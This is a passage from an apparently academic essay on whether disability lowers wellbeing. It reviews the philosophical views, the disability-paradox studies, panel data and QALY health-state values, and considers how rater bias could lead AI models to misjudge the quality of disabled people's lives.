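Defenders of the mere-difference view might appeal to risk, since blindness is more likely than sight to make a child unhappy. Andrić and Wündisch object that this explanation depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes from prejudice, the explanation would not apply in an imagined society without prejudice. If it comes from blindness itself, the mere-difference view is hard to defend, unless an unusually large number of blind people also do unusually well, which would offset the risk on average. Andrić and Wündisch see no realistic reason to expect that.

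Choices made before conception raise a different problem, because they determine which child will exist. McMahan imagines a woman who takes an aphrodisiac, knowing that it will destroy the egg she has just released and replace it with a damaged one, and then conceives a disabled child. McMahan thinks she acts wrongly, and argues that people who oppose screening for disability cannot consistently agree that she does. Yet this child would never have existed without the drug, and McMahan argues in *Preventing the Existence of People with Disabilities* that coming into existence with a life worth living cannot be bad for a child. The woman's choice may be wrong because another child would have had a better life, or because her motive is frivolous. Only the first explanation supports the bad-difference view.

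Savulescu and Kahane (2009) argue in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life* that parents have a significant moral reason to select the child who can expect the most wellbeing. This principle counts against selecting a disabled child only if disability lowers expected wellbeing, so it applies the bad-difference view without independently supporting it. Ness and Barclay argue instead that parents must give their children a good range of relationships and projects, but need not maximise their wellbeing. Some choices that do not maximise wellbeing could then be permissible even if the bad-difference view is true.

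Barnes's reply covers most cases involving adults but not disabilities caused before birth. How much this gap matters depends on how far we trust the widespread sense that causing such disabilities is wrong. Barnes suspects that people have this sense because they already believe disability is bad. Kahane and Savulescu answer, correctly, that philosophers routinely test theories against such reactions, but these reactions come largely from the majority whose judgement is in doubt. McMahan mentions people who would let a deaf couple alter a fetus's ears so that their child would be deaf. He sets them aside because nearly all of them deny that deafness is a disability. Still, their view suggests that the reaction is weaker among people who value the way of life in question.

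### Adaptive preferences

The causing-disability objection does not depend on what disabled people report about their own lives. Another objection challenges those reports as adaptive preferences. Jon Elster thought the fox's low opinion of the grapes in Aesop's fable was suspect because the fox formed it unreflectively, in response to not being able to get them. For Martha Nussbaum, a preference is suspect when the person has settled for a poor option. Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well off people are, because people in plainly deprived circumstances can be satisfied. On Sen's view, a disabled woman could describe her feelings with complete accuracy and still be badly off.

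Adaptation covers several processes, some more suspect than others. A man who loses his sight may learn to read braille, which improves his life on almost any theory of wellbeing. He may give up driving and take up swimming, which helps on a desire theory if his new goals are easier to meet. He may also get used to an unpleasant situation. A hedonist would count that as an improvement if the man now feels better, but an objective-list theorist would ask whether he had gained anything besides comfort. A finding that disabled people adapt therefore does not show that they misreport their wellbeing.

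Barnes replies that the objection assumes disability is bad. This reply is most effective against Nussbaum's version, which requires a prior judgement that being disabled is a poor option. It is less effective against Elster's, which depends only on how the preference arose. But Elster's version does not fit many disabled people well. The fox in his example wanted the grapes before he found he couldn't have them, while a woman deaf from birth may never have wanted to hear a symphony. Rebecca Atkinson was inclined to refuse a cure that she thought might become available, so what she was rejecting was at least partly within her reach.

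Serene Khader offered a stricter definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about women in poor countries. She calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up if conditions improved. One could test for this by giving a disabled man an accessible home, a decent income and a reliable assistant, then asking him again about his life. If he now wants much more than he used to, his earlier contentment was probably adaptive in her sense. If he is still glad of his life as a disabled person, there is less reason to doubt him. The test requires some account of basic flourishing, so it cannot settle a dispute about what flourishing includes.

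Joseph Stramondo objects to singling out disabled people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on his work to argue that any test for adaptive preferences should apply equally to people who emigrate, marry or have children. New parents often reorganise their goals around a baby and then report that they would never go back, yet few philosophers dismiss their testimony.

Non-disabled people have also adapted to the lives they have. A hearing rater grew up with sound, built friendships and pleasures around it, and never had a serious chance of a life in sign language. If preferring the life one is used to makes a disabled person's judgment unreliable, it makes the rater's judgment unreliable as well. This objection is fair, but it casts the same doubt on both groups and does not show that disabled people are right.

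People who have lived both with and without a disability can compare the two, but their evidence is hard to interpret. Ness and Barclay describe Mike May, who lost his sight at three and had it restored at 46. He found the amount of visual information exhausting for months, and he later learned that many people in his position become depressed. Restored sight is usually poor, which may explain some of the depression. A person who has just gained or lost an ability also has to adjust, so their early judgment may reflect the difficulty of adjusting more than the quality of either life.

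### Campbell and Stramondo's middle position

Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo think both sides generalise too much. In *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017), they consider four readings of the claim that disability is typically bad and argue that it is false on each of them, but they also decline to call disability simply neutral. They think most disabilities are neutral in themselves, so the bare fact of not hearing, for example, makes a life neither better nor worse. However, the effects of a disability vary too much for a simple rule.

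They explain the variation by calling disability a "high-impact trait". A thumb that bends unusually far back makes almost no difference to a life, but deafness can affect a person's language, friends, work and marriage, and through each of these it can make life better or worse. The effect depends heavily on the condition, since deafness is usually painless and Duchenne muscular dystrophy is progressive. It also depends heavily on the person, since a retired piano teacher and a child of signing parents have very different reasons to care about hearing. The setting matters too. The same child may thrive at a school where others sign and be lonely at one where nobody does.

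An average can hide all this. Suppose a disability is bad for 40% of people, good for another 40% and neutral for the remaining 20%. The gains and losses could cancel out, making the average neutral even though most people are better or worse off. Averages can also hide differences in risk. If one operation always leaves patients with slightly stiff limbs, and another is harmless 98% of the time but causes total paralysis and severe chronic pain in the other 2%, the average loss might be the same, but many patients would still strongly prefer one to the other. An AI model that had learned an accurate average for deafness could therefore give poor advice to most deaf people who consulted it.

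Some conditions seem bad in themselves. Bognar (2016), in *Is disability mere difference?*, describes one that can cause constant, unbearable pain, and argues that living with it can be worse than not existing. Campbell and Stramondo allow exceptions for conditions that essentially involve pain. Ness and Barclay agree that chronic pain can severely reduce wellbeing, and they quote Lynley Adams, a former school department head. A pelvic fracture left her in permanent pain and unable to walk, drive, work or dress herself, and she spent two years trying to come to terms with the loss. Later she discovered a love of writing and came to enjoy time in her garden, which improved her life but did not make the pain itself good.

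Fatigue and depression raise similar problems for the mere-difference view. The philosopher Susan Wendell, who has a chronic illness that causes severe fatigue, argued in *Unhealthy Disabled* (2001) that some burdens of being ill would remain however just society became. Some people with such illnesses want a cure as well as an end to prejudice. The novelist William Styron wrote in *Darkness Visible* (1990) that people who have not had severe depression cannot imagine its pain. If he was right, outsiders may rate life with depression too high. Premise 2 of the numbered argument, that outsiders who misjudge disabled lives mostly rate them too low, may then hold for only some disabilities.

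Intellectual disability is another disputed case. In *The Complicated but Plain Relationship of Intellectual Disability and Well-being*, Gould (2020) challenges Campbell and Stramondo's refusal to generalise and argues that intellectual disability in particular is harmful. Barnes limits her defence of the mere-difference view to physical disability, so she and Gould could both be right.

The middle position is also compatible with the weak version of the bad-difference view. Even if outcomes vary enormously, a disabled person chosen at random could still be somewhat more likely to be worse off than better off. It is much harder to establish whether that would remain true in a society without prejudice, because nobody has lived in one and people disagree about what it would be like.

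### Lower wellbeing and lesser worth

People on both sides sometimes take the claim that a condition lowers wellbeing to mean that the lives of people with it count for less. Defenders of the bad-difference view generally reject the claim that these lives count for less. According to Daily Nous' *Free Speech at Oxford (updated with an important correction)*, students cited one of Savulescu's articles as objectionably ableist. In that article, he argues that some conditions, such as poor memory, tend to make lives worse, but he denies that people with them deserve less respect or are less valuable.

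The further moral claim linking the two might be that the importance of saving a life depends on how much wellbeing it will contain. Anyone who accepts that claim should apply it to everyone, which would rank a lonely widower below a happy newlywed. Most people would find that repellent. McMahan holds that ending a life to avoid disability is permissible, if at all, only for fetuses and perhaps newborns. He bases that limit on his view of the moral status of fetuses and infants, so showing that disabled adults flourish would not by itself refute it. His view also does not imply that a disabled adult's life counts for less.

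In ordinary speech the two claims are harder to separate. Someone who calls a disabled man's death "a mercy" may mean that he was in pain, that his life mattered less, or both. A language model that learns from such remarks could pick up the second meaning along with the first. Critics of the bad-difference view therefore have reason to worry about how people will use it, even if its defenders are careful.

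### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest, including that many disabled people have good lives. Their remaining differences matter for four questions about AI.

1. Are disabled people's reports about their own lives reliable? Graham and Naci (2021), in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, describe one explanation of the disability paradox on which they are not, because people adjusting to a new condition may deny its effects or lower the standards by which they judge their lives.
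2. When outsiders give a lower rating, are they predicting badly, or do they value different things? Graham and Naci also describe the "focusing illusion", in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, such as a wheelchair. Better information could correct that. It would not change the mind of a rater who correctly expects a deaf woman to be happy and still ranks her life lower because it contains no music.
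3. Does training on raters' comparisons carry their low rating into an AI model? A philosopher on either side could answer yes or no, since the answer depends on how the training works.
4. Do finished models rate disabled lives low when they describe people, give advice or choose whom to save? If they do, the bad-difference view could justify the rating only if the gap were no larger than the real difference in wellbeing, and it would not justify treating anyone's life as less worth saving.

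## What disabled people report and what others expect

The phrase "disability paradox" comes from *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999), which reports semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent.

The other 45.7% did not, so the finding is more mixed than the article's subtitle, "high quality of life against all odds", suggests. The 153 interviews help explain why people judge their lives as they do, and they are enough to show that good lives with serious disabilities are not isolated exceptions. But they don't reliably establish how common such lives are, because people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse or cannot speak. They also can't show how far outsiders misjudge disabled people, or whether the same people would have been happier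 without their disabilities.

### Reports beside predictions

To measure the outsiders' mistake, researchers have to ask both groups about the same condition. In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues surveyed 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres and compared their answers with those of 128 people who had survived an injury high on the spine, which usually affects the arms as well as the legs. Only 18% of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal injury, while 92% of the survivors were glad to be alive. Only 17% of the staff expected that their quality of life would be average or better, while 86% of the survivors said theirs was.

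Emergency staff help decide how aggressively to treat a newly injured patient. Some 41% of them thought resuscitation after severe spinal injury was too aggressive, and 28% thought a patient's future quality of life should influence which treatments to provide. Gerhart and Corbet report that 45% would want only pain relief if they were injured themselves. Emergency staff see patients in the first hours after an injury and probably seldom meet them years later, which may partly explain the staff's pessimism.

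Survivors might still exaggerate their happiness, or remember good days better than bad ones. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, avoided both problems by recording moods as they occurred. They gave handheld computers to 49 people with kidney failure who were on dialysis, in which a machine filtered their blood three times a week, and to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the computers beeped at random moments each day, and each time the person recorded their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Most people answered about 40 times. At the end of the week, both groups read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their moods would be if they lived that way. The patients also estimated their moods in a life without kidney disease.

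| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own typical week, estimated afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy group expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on balance, but the moods patients recorded were pleasant on balance. The patients' moods were slightly lower than the healthy group's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups reported similar levels of pain, tiredness and overall life satisfaction. When the patients looked back over the week, their estimate of their average mood matched their recorded mood exactly, which is hard to reconcile with the stereotype that disabled people claim to be happier than they are. The healthy group remembered their week as worse than they had recorded.

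The patients also wrongly thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill. Healthy people's recorded moods were barely better than theirs. A person can therefore report accurately how their life feels but misjudge how it would have felt without the disability. This qualifies Barnes's confidence in disabled people's testimony, at least when they compare their lives with the ones they would have had without a disability.

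### What doctors believe

Doctors also seem to underestimate disabled people's quality of life, although they meet more disabled people than the public does. Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed American outpatient physicians in 2019 and 2020. *Have Almost Fifty Years Of Disability Civil Rights Laws Achieved Equitable Care?* reports that 82.4% of them said people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than non-disabled people. Only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as others.

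The first figure does not prove that the doctors were wrong, though it is widely taken as proof of prejudice. Large surveys in Britain also find lower average satisfaction among people whose disabilities keep them out of work. Doctors may be right that significant disability lowers quality of life a little on average, but they are probably wrong if they expect misery.

Other beliefs are plainly false and do harm. Doctors often assume that disabled people are not sexually active, for example, and so fail to recommend screening for cervical cancer. *Health inequities among persons with disabilities*, a review of research from around the world, describes an American study in which 80.1% of occupational and physical therapy assistants preferred working with non-disabled people and 7.6% preferred working with disabled people. *'I Am Not The Doctor For You'* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022)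 analysed three focus groups in which some doctors admitted trying to discharge disabled patients from their practices. They complained of overwork and of too little payment for accommodations, so low expectations about disabled lives were not their only reason.

An AI company that wanted better judgements about disability might hire doctors to rate its model's medical replies. The doctors would catch errors about drugs and symptoms, but the emergency staff's answers suggest that some would also have a low estimate of how good disabled people's lives are.

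### When someone else answers

Some disabled people find it hard to answer a questionnaire, so researchers ask a proxy, usually a relative or carer. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (Ijezie, Healy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies and found that adults with Down syndrome rated their quality of life higher than their proxies did. Proxies know the person well, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their lower ratings, as it might a stranger's.

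It is less clear who is right. Adults with Down syndrome can have trouble speaking or understanding a question, and some may give answers that do not reflect their views. Proxies can also be inaccurate, since a tired parent may rate their own week instead of the adult's. The studies also used 51 instruments, only four of them designed for people with Down syndrome, so some of the disagreement may come from poor questions. Eleven of the 39 studies asked only proxies, and anyone who relied on those would probably underestimate how satisfied these adults say they are.

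People with Down syndrome rated their lives highly, but most still wanted more independence, relationships and a larger part in their communities. Only seven of the studies reported that they had a good quality of life centred on relationships and making their own choices. A model that learned only that they are happy might encourage a young man with Down syndrome who wants his own flat to stay at home.

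### Losses after becoming disabled

None of these studies followed people from before they became disabled. Panel surveys can, because they interview the same people every year and some of them become disabled. In a 2007 article, the psychologist Richard Lucas used two such surveys, one German and one British. In the larger sample, 679 people became disabled, and Lucas had about seven years of their answers from before onset and seven from after.

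Their happiness fell and mostly stayed down. Across the two surveys, the drop ranged from 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. A drop of one standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the population to below about five in every six people. Lucas concluded that "adaptation is not inevitable" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*).

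Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found a less bleak result in the same surveys. Their main analysis covered British people who described themselves as long-term sick or disabled and unable to work. Those who also could not manage one or more everyday activities, such as climbing stairs or dressing, counted as severely disabled. On a scale from 1 to 7, non-disabled people rated their life satisfaction at 5.28 on average, moderately disabled people at 4.69 and severely disabled people at 4.05.

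Those gaps overstate the effect of disability, because people who became disabled had already been less satisfied than average. The economists followed 61 people for at least five years in a row. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before onset, fell to 3.7 in the year they became disabled, and rose to 4.1 two years later. In a very small group disabled by accidents, satisfaction fell by nearly two points and then rose by slightly more than half that amount.

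The two analyses disagree mainly about recovery, and Oswald and Powdthavee think the statistical method is the likely reason. A random-effects model, which uses differences between people as well as changes in each person's life, showed no recovery in the British data. Lucas's method was closer to this one. A fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves at other times, showed that people recovered about half of the initial loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. The fixed-effects model is probably the better guide to the effects of disability, since it removes lasting differences between people who become disabled and people who do not.

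On that method, people disabled for three years or more were still less satisfied, by about 0.2 points if moderately disabled and 0.4 points if severely disabled. Those losses are about a third of the raw gaps between disabled and non-disabled people. The calculation probably understates the full loss because it holds income constant, which leaves out any unhappiness from losing a wage. Some people had also been getting slowly ill for years before they called themselves disabled, which makes the fall at onset look smaller. But the sample makes the estimated loss larger, because it leaves out every disabled person with a job, including people like the deaf woman who is content with her work and friends.

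More recent panel studies also show that losses in wellbeing are common and vary in size. Poole (2022) followed working-age people in Britain between 2009 and 2018 and found that the severity of a disability had the largest influence on how much wellbeing changed. In the first year, a short-term but severe disability lowered satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

*An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (Hashmi, Keating and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,724 Australians for up to ten years after they reported a disability in 2011. About 33% had high quality-of-life scores throughout, 36.5% had low scores, 18.9% started in the middle and improved, and 11.6% started fairly high and declined. The researchers calculated the scores from answers about matters such as pain, energy and physical functioning, weighted by other people's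 preferences, and did not ask participants how satisfied they were. A wheelchair user who loves her life would lose points for not being able to walk, so the low group may include people who would call their lives good.

### How a good life can contain a real loss

The interviews measure how people rate their lives at the time, and the panels measure how those ratings change, so their findings can all be true of one person. A woman might rate her life 8 out of 10 before a spinal injury, 5 in the year after it and 7 from then on. An interviewer who meets her later will record a good quality of life, while a panel survey will record a lasting loss of one point.

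Severely disabled people's answers in the British survey varied much more than other people's. Their average was near the middle of the scale, but many were satisfied and many were miserable. The Australian figures show a similar split. Albrecht and Devlieger's 54.3% and the lasting falls Lucas found could easily come from the same population.

The panel results fit the weak version of the bad-difference view, which holds that a disability is more likely than not to make someone worse off. They do not establish that view, because they cannot separate the effects of an impairment from those of inaccessible homes and employers who will not hire disabled people.

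If someone newly paralysed asks an AI model what to expect, an accurate reply would say that the first year is often very hard, that many people recover some or most of their satisfaction with life, and that nearly all the spinal injury survivors in one comparison were glad to be alive. A rater who preferred an entirely hopeful reply would also be training the model to mislead people, by being too optimistic rather than too pessimistic.

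### Why outsiders guess too low

Healthy people seem to underestimate how far a person adapts. Dialysis patients had adapted so much that researchers could not find a clear difference in mood between them and healthy people, although the patients had been on dialysis for only about three years on average. Research on people with ALS, which progressively paralyses the body and kills half of patients within three years of diagnosis, suggests a better description of adaptation than "giving up", which is how critics sometimes understand the word.

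*A Matter of Taste?* (Pols and Limburg, 2015) draws on interviews with 11 Dutch patients who were considering a feeding tube or already had one, and on a colleague's material about 28 others. One patient, Piet, had once said he would not want to go on if he needed a tube. He had also dreaded using a wheelchair, but now he asked his wife to push him in one so they could go out together. Another, Mr Jansen, refused a tube until he choked so badly that his family thought he was dying. He then began to look forward to it because it would solve a problem he now had, not because his standards had dropped. Healthy people tend to leave out that problem when they imagine having a tube.

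Pols and Limburg use these cases to reject part of Albrecht and Devlieger's explanation of the paradox. Albrecht and Devlieger thought that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people and one's surroundings. Pols and Limburg found that patients did not weigh good things against bad. Lasting impairments became facts of life that patients hardly considered when judging how well they lived. Mrs Ralphs, who could no longer get out of bed, talked about her clear mind and the birthday party her three children had given her. Nausea and fatigue were different, because they stopped patients from enjoying anything else. The study is small, but unlike the idea of balance, it explains why someone who can hardly move can call life good while someone with a milder condition and constant nausea cannot.

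The focusing illusion may also mislead outsiders. A person imagining dialysis thinks about needles and machines, and forgets that most of the week would consist of meals, television and conversation, as it does now. The dialysis patients' own mistake fits this explanation. They knew what the treatment was like, so ignorance cannot explain why they overestimated the benefit of never having needed it. But Riis and colleagues point to earlier experiments that make that explanation less plausible, and suggest that patients may instead have imagined the joy of being cured, which people would soon get used to.

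Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that disabled people recalibrate the scale. After years of illness, someone may call a day "very pleasant" that they would once have called "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubted it because the gap between patients and outsiders had grown in an earlier study with more sharply defined scales and had persisted in another with scales that recalibration could not affect. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, agrees that recalibration cannot be the main cause. Oswald and Powdthavee add that their disabled respondents went on reporting lower satisfaction for years, which people who had simply rescaled their answers would not do.

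One of the dialysis results still leaves room for some recalibration. The patients estimated mood in a healthy life at 1.16, but healthy people recorded only 0.83. Riis and colleagues infer that the patients were wrong about healthy people's moods, but the patients may instead have been right and given the same moods higher scores than healthy people did. If that explained the whole difference, the patients' scores would be 0.33 too high. Their mood would then be 0.37 on the healthy group's scale, still far above the −0.38 that the healthy group imagined.

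Disabled lives could also look better in these studies than they are, because the unhappiest people may have died, dropped out or refused to take part. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients agreed to join the study, so the researchers gave a short questionnaire to many of those who declined. The decliners who answered reported an average mood of 0.74, almost the same as the participants' average. In the British panel, becoming disabled did not make people significantly more likely to drop out the following year.

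The spinal injury study has no such check, but selection would have to be extreme to explain its result. Even if the 128 survivors were only half of those the researchers should have counted, and all the missing people regretted being alive, the share who were glad would fall from 92% to 46%. That is still more than double the share of emergency staff who predicted they would be glad after such an injury. Selection is a bigger problem for claims about disabled people as a whole. Telephone surveys miss many deaf people, household surveys miss people in institutions, and the dialysis study left out patients who were blind or deaf or had dementia.

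Circumstances explain a good deal of the variation in how healthy disabled people feel. In *Explaining the disability paradox*, Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012) analysed a Swiss health survey of 18,760 people, looking for pairs of variables that remained linked after accounting for all the others. Impairment had no direct link to how healthy people felt. The two were linked only through circumstances, such as social support, marriage, income and paid work, and then through limits on what the person could do. On this account, losing some hearing makes people feel unhealthy mainly when it stops them from doing things, and good support makes that less likely.

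The researchers conclude that the paradox seems to disappear once circumstances are taken into account. That conclusion is too strong for a survey that questioned people only once, since poor health can also lead to the loss of a job or a marriage. The researchers' definition of impairment was also very broad. It included poor sleep and lack of energy, so 70% of the sample had at least one impairment. And circumstances explain the outsiders' error only if outsiders imagine disabled people in bad circumstances, which they may well do. James, another of the Dutch patients, was worse off with a feeding tube because he spent his days at home waiting for nurses to change the bags. An outsider who imagined every patient living like James would misjudge the man who used the hours he saved on meals to draw.

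### Differences between conditions

People disabled early in life tend to report better health than people disabled later. In *Age at disability onset and self-reported health status*, Jamoom, Horner-Johnson and colleagues (2008) used a telephone survey of 11,905 disabled American adults. After adjusting for age, they found that 25% of those disabled by age 21 called their health fair or poor, compared with 41% of those disabled between 22 and 44 and more than half of those disabled later. The difference shrank but remained when they also adjusted for education, employment and other factors.

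This may be because someone disabled from childhood builds a life around the disability and has no earlier life to grieve for, or because the causes of disability differ with age. Cerebral palsy can limit how a person moves and speaks without making them ill, while many older people become disabled through arthritis or heart disease. The researchers could not separate the two explanations, and they asked about health, not happiness. Still, a rater who pictures losing their hearing is imagining becoming disabled later in life.

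Adjusting to a worsening condition is harder than adjusting to a stable one because what people have to adjust to keeps changing. The ALS patients kept revising their limits as the disease advanced. Those whose illness began with trouble swallowing were the happiest with their tubes, because they could still walk and use their arms in the time they gained. Patients who were already paralysed when they needed a tube often gained little from it. An estimate of quality of life with ALS would be almost useless if it didn't mention the stage of the disease or the help available.

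The type of impairment also matters. The Australian researchers calculated the odds of having a low quality of life throughout the decade rather than a high one. A sensory disability, such as deafness or blindness, multiplied these odds by about 1.5, a physical disability by 3.5, and a psychosocial disability, which includes mental illness, by 6.1. The researchers' measure counts mental health and physical functioning directly, so part of this pattern follows from how they calculated the scores. The pattern still fits the philosophers' suspicion that deafness is one of the easiest cases for the mere-difference view and depression one of the hardest.

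Pain and exhaustion can affect how people rate their own health more than visible disability does. For *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (2021), Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues interviewed 28 people four to six months after a stroke. Eight had significant physical disabilities but called their health good or excellent, while seven had hardly any physical disability but called theirs fair or poor. The first group spoke of steady progress and encouragement from friends and therapists. The second often described pain, tiredness, low mood and worry about the future. An outsider would probably notice the physical disabilities and miss the fatigue, and so might rate the first group's health too low and the second's too high.

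Patients diagnosed as vegetative have given almost no testimony about their lives, though brain scans show that around 15% of them are aware. In one survey that Graham cites, 82% of health professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. One patient, 12 years after being diagnosed as vegetative, learned to answer questions by imagining different activities in a scanner. He indicated that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television. His answers are a reason not to treat the professionals' preferences as evidence of what these patients feel, though one man's answers cannot show how others fare. The professionals might also refuse such a life for reasons other than expecting it to be unhappy.

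### How much of the gap is the outsiders' error

In the dialysis study, the healthy group rated their typical mood at 0.67 and predicted that it would be −0.38 on dialysis, a fall of 1.05. The recorded moods of the two groups differed by only 0.13. This suggests, as a rough estimate, that nearly 90% of the fall they expected would not have happened.

That estimate could understate how much lower the patients' mood is. Because the study was small, the true difference might be as large as about 0.3. Patients might also rate the same mood higher than healthy people do, which could add another 0.33. Even with both corrections at their largest, the real fall would be about 0.65, and the healthy group would still have overestimated it by about 60%.

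Outsiders were even further off when they predicted whether survivors of spinal injury would be glad to be alive. But nobody measured the same survivors before they were injured, so outsiders may have been right that the injury made many of them less happy. The Down syndrome studies show that people with the condition and those who know them best disagree, but not how much of the disagreement is due to mistakes by the proxies.

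The first two premises of the argument about AI are that outsiders misjudge disabled lives and that they mostly rate them too low. These results support both premises for several physical conditions to which people have had time to adjust. The support is much weaker for depression, constant pain and the early months after an injury. People in these situations often report low wellbeing themselves, and outsiders may not notice how low it is. A system trained to raise its estimate of every disabled life by the same amount would correct the error about dialysis but overrate life with chronic pain.

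## A precedent in health economics: values taken from the general public

For decades, health economists have asked members of the public to judge life with conditions that most of them have never had. They turn the answers into numbers that health services use to help decide which treatments to buy. In England, NICE advises the National Health Service on whether a treatment is worth its price. Health economists have deliberately built a system on pooled preferences and published the results. According to the numbered argument, any such system will copy the majority's low estimate of disabled lives.

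### How answers become numbers

The standard method is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine 10 years in a certain condition, followed by death, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. Someone who finds 10 years in the condition and 6 in full health equally good has given the condition a value of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. On this scale, full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The average of many people's answers is the condition's health-state value.

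Some people would rather die at once than spend any time in the condition, so no shorter healthy life will match it. The interviewer then adds healthy years before the time in the condition. Suppose someone considers 5 healthy years as good as 10 healthy years followed by 10 in the condition. That person would give up 5 healthy years to avoid 10 bad ones, so the value is −5 ÷ 10, or −0.5. Economists call such a condition a state worse than dead. Nothing limits how far an answer can fall below zero, and a few extreme answers could drag down the average, so researchers usually set a floor of −1. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, calls this choice rather arbitrary.

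The conditions come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three possible answers in each area, giving 243 health states, and a newer version has five, giving 3,125. Asking people about every state would be impractical, so researchers ask about a selection and fit a statistical model that estimates how much each problem lowers a state's value from 1, the value of full health. The resulting list of values, called a value set, does not reflect anything the questionnaire leaves out. A deaf woman who reports no problems in the five areas scores 1, so the value set does not discount her life, but it also gives no weight to her signing community.

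The UK has just replaced its value set. According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from a professional society for health economists, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults from all four nations in 2023 and had each value ten health states. The worst state has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the previous set, which dates from the 1990s. Anxiety or depression now lowers a value more than it did then, as does trouble with usual activities. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, from the drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set.

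In the old set, 84 of the 243 health states (34.6%) have values below zero, meaning that the British public rated them worse than death. The worst state still has a value below zero in the new set.

### What a low or negative value does

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life multiplied by its health-state value. Saving a person who then lives 10 years in full health yields 10 QALYs, while saving someone whose condition has a value of 0.6 for the same 10 years yields 6. A health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY, the threshold Schneider assumes, will spend up to £200,000 to save the first person and £120,000 to save the second. In practice, agencies assess treatments for groups of patients rather than choosing between two individuals, so the loss falls on people whose condition persists after the treatment has saved them.

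Defenders reply that most people say they would give up some of their lifespan for better health. They conclude that a year in poor health is worth less to those people, and that a service trying to do the most good with its budget should count it as less. This reply depends on a moral claim that also implies ranking the lonely widower below the happy newlywed. Health economists avoid that ranking mainly because the EQ-5D has no question about loneliness.

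Schneider, a health economist, focuses on values below zero. He imagines Alice, whose condition has a value of −0.1 and who will live for 10 years on her current treatment. A new treatment costs the same and would let her live for 20. Her total would fall from −1 QALY to −2, so the extra decade counts as a loss. However much Alice wanted the new treatment, it would have to save more than £20,000 to count as good value.

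Officials would probably notice that result and overrule it. Schneider expects them to fund a ventilator for a patient with advanced ALS whatever the calculation showed. He is more worried about negative values hidden in an average. Bob and Claire have the same disease as Alice, with values of 0.2 and 0.4. A new drug would give each patient 10 more years for an extra £38,000, the figure Schneider uses. For Bob and Claire alone, the average gain is 3 QALYs, at about £12,700 per QALY, and the drug passes. When Alice is included, the average gain falls to 1.67 QALYs and the cost rises to about £22,800 per QALY, so all three lose the drug. If Alice's life counted as zero, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and the drug would pass. Bob and Claire each lose 10 years because the public rates Alice's condition as worse than death.

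When NICE assessed nusinersen, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, in 2019, the main analysis for one group of patients gave negative values to four of the seven states in which a patient was alive, so longer survival in those states lowered the drug's estimated benefit. In a study of 2,073 people waiting for a hip replacement, the median value was 0.36, but 18.9% of them were in a state with a negative value. Schneider estimates that about 1.5% of adults in England are in such a state.

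He gives three reasons for ignoring the public's judgement that these people would be better off dead. One is ignorance, since the focusing illusion distorts what people imagine. By comparison, researchers in Sweden asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health by time trade-off, and the resulting value set has no negative values, with the worst state valued at 0.34.

The comparison between Britain and Sweden is striking, but it has two weaknesses. Few people in the very worst health states are well enough to answer a survey, so the Swedish figure for those states is probably less reliable than the rest. Values also differ between countries for reasons other than who answers. The share of states valued below zero runs from 2% in Zimbabwe's value set to 60% in Singapore's, so some of the difference between Britain and Sweden may come from culture or from how interviewers asked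 the question.

Schneider's next reason holds even if the public is perfectly informed. Interviewers ask people what they would want for themselves, not how to share out treatment. A man who would rather die than be confined to bed has not said that the health service should refuse treatment to bedridden people who want to live, and he would probably be appalled if it used his answer that way. Finally, if some people did want others to die sooner, Schneider thinks society should disregard that wish, as it disregards racist preferences. Johnson made much the same objection to Singer.

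Schneider proposes only that no year of anyone's life count as less than zero. Alice's decade would still be worth nothing, and Bob's would be worth 2 QALYs. Schneider also admits that negative values sometimes help people in the states rated below zero. Under the old British values, moving someone from the worst state to full health for a year counts as a gain of 1.59 QALYs, more than the gain from giving a healthy person an extra year.

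### The public's values or the patients'

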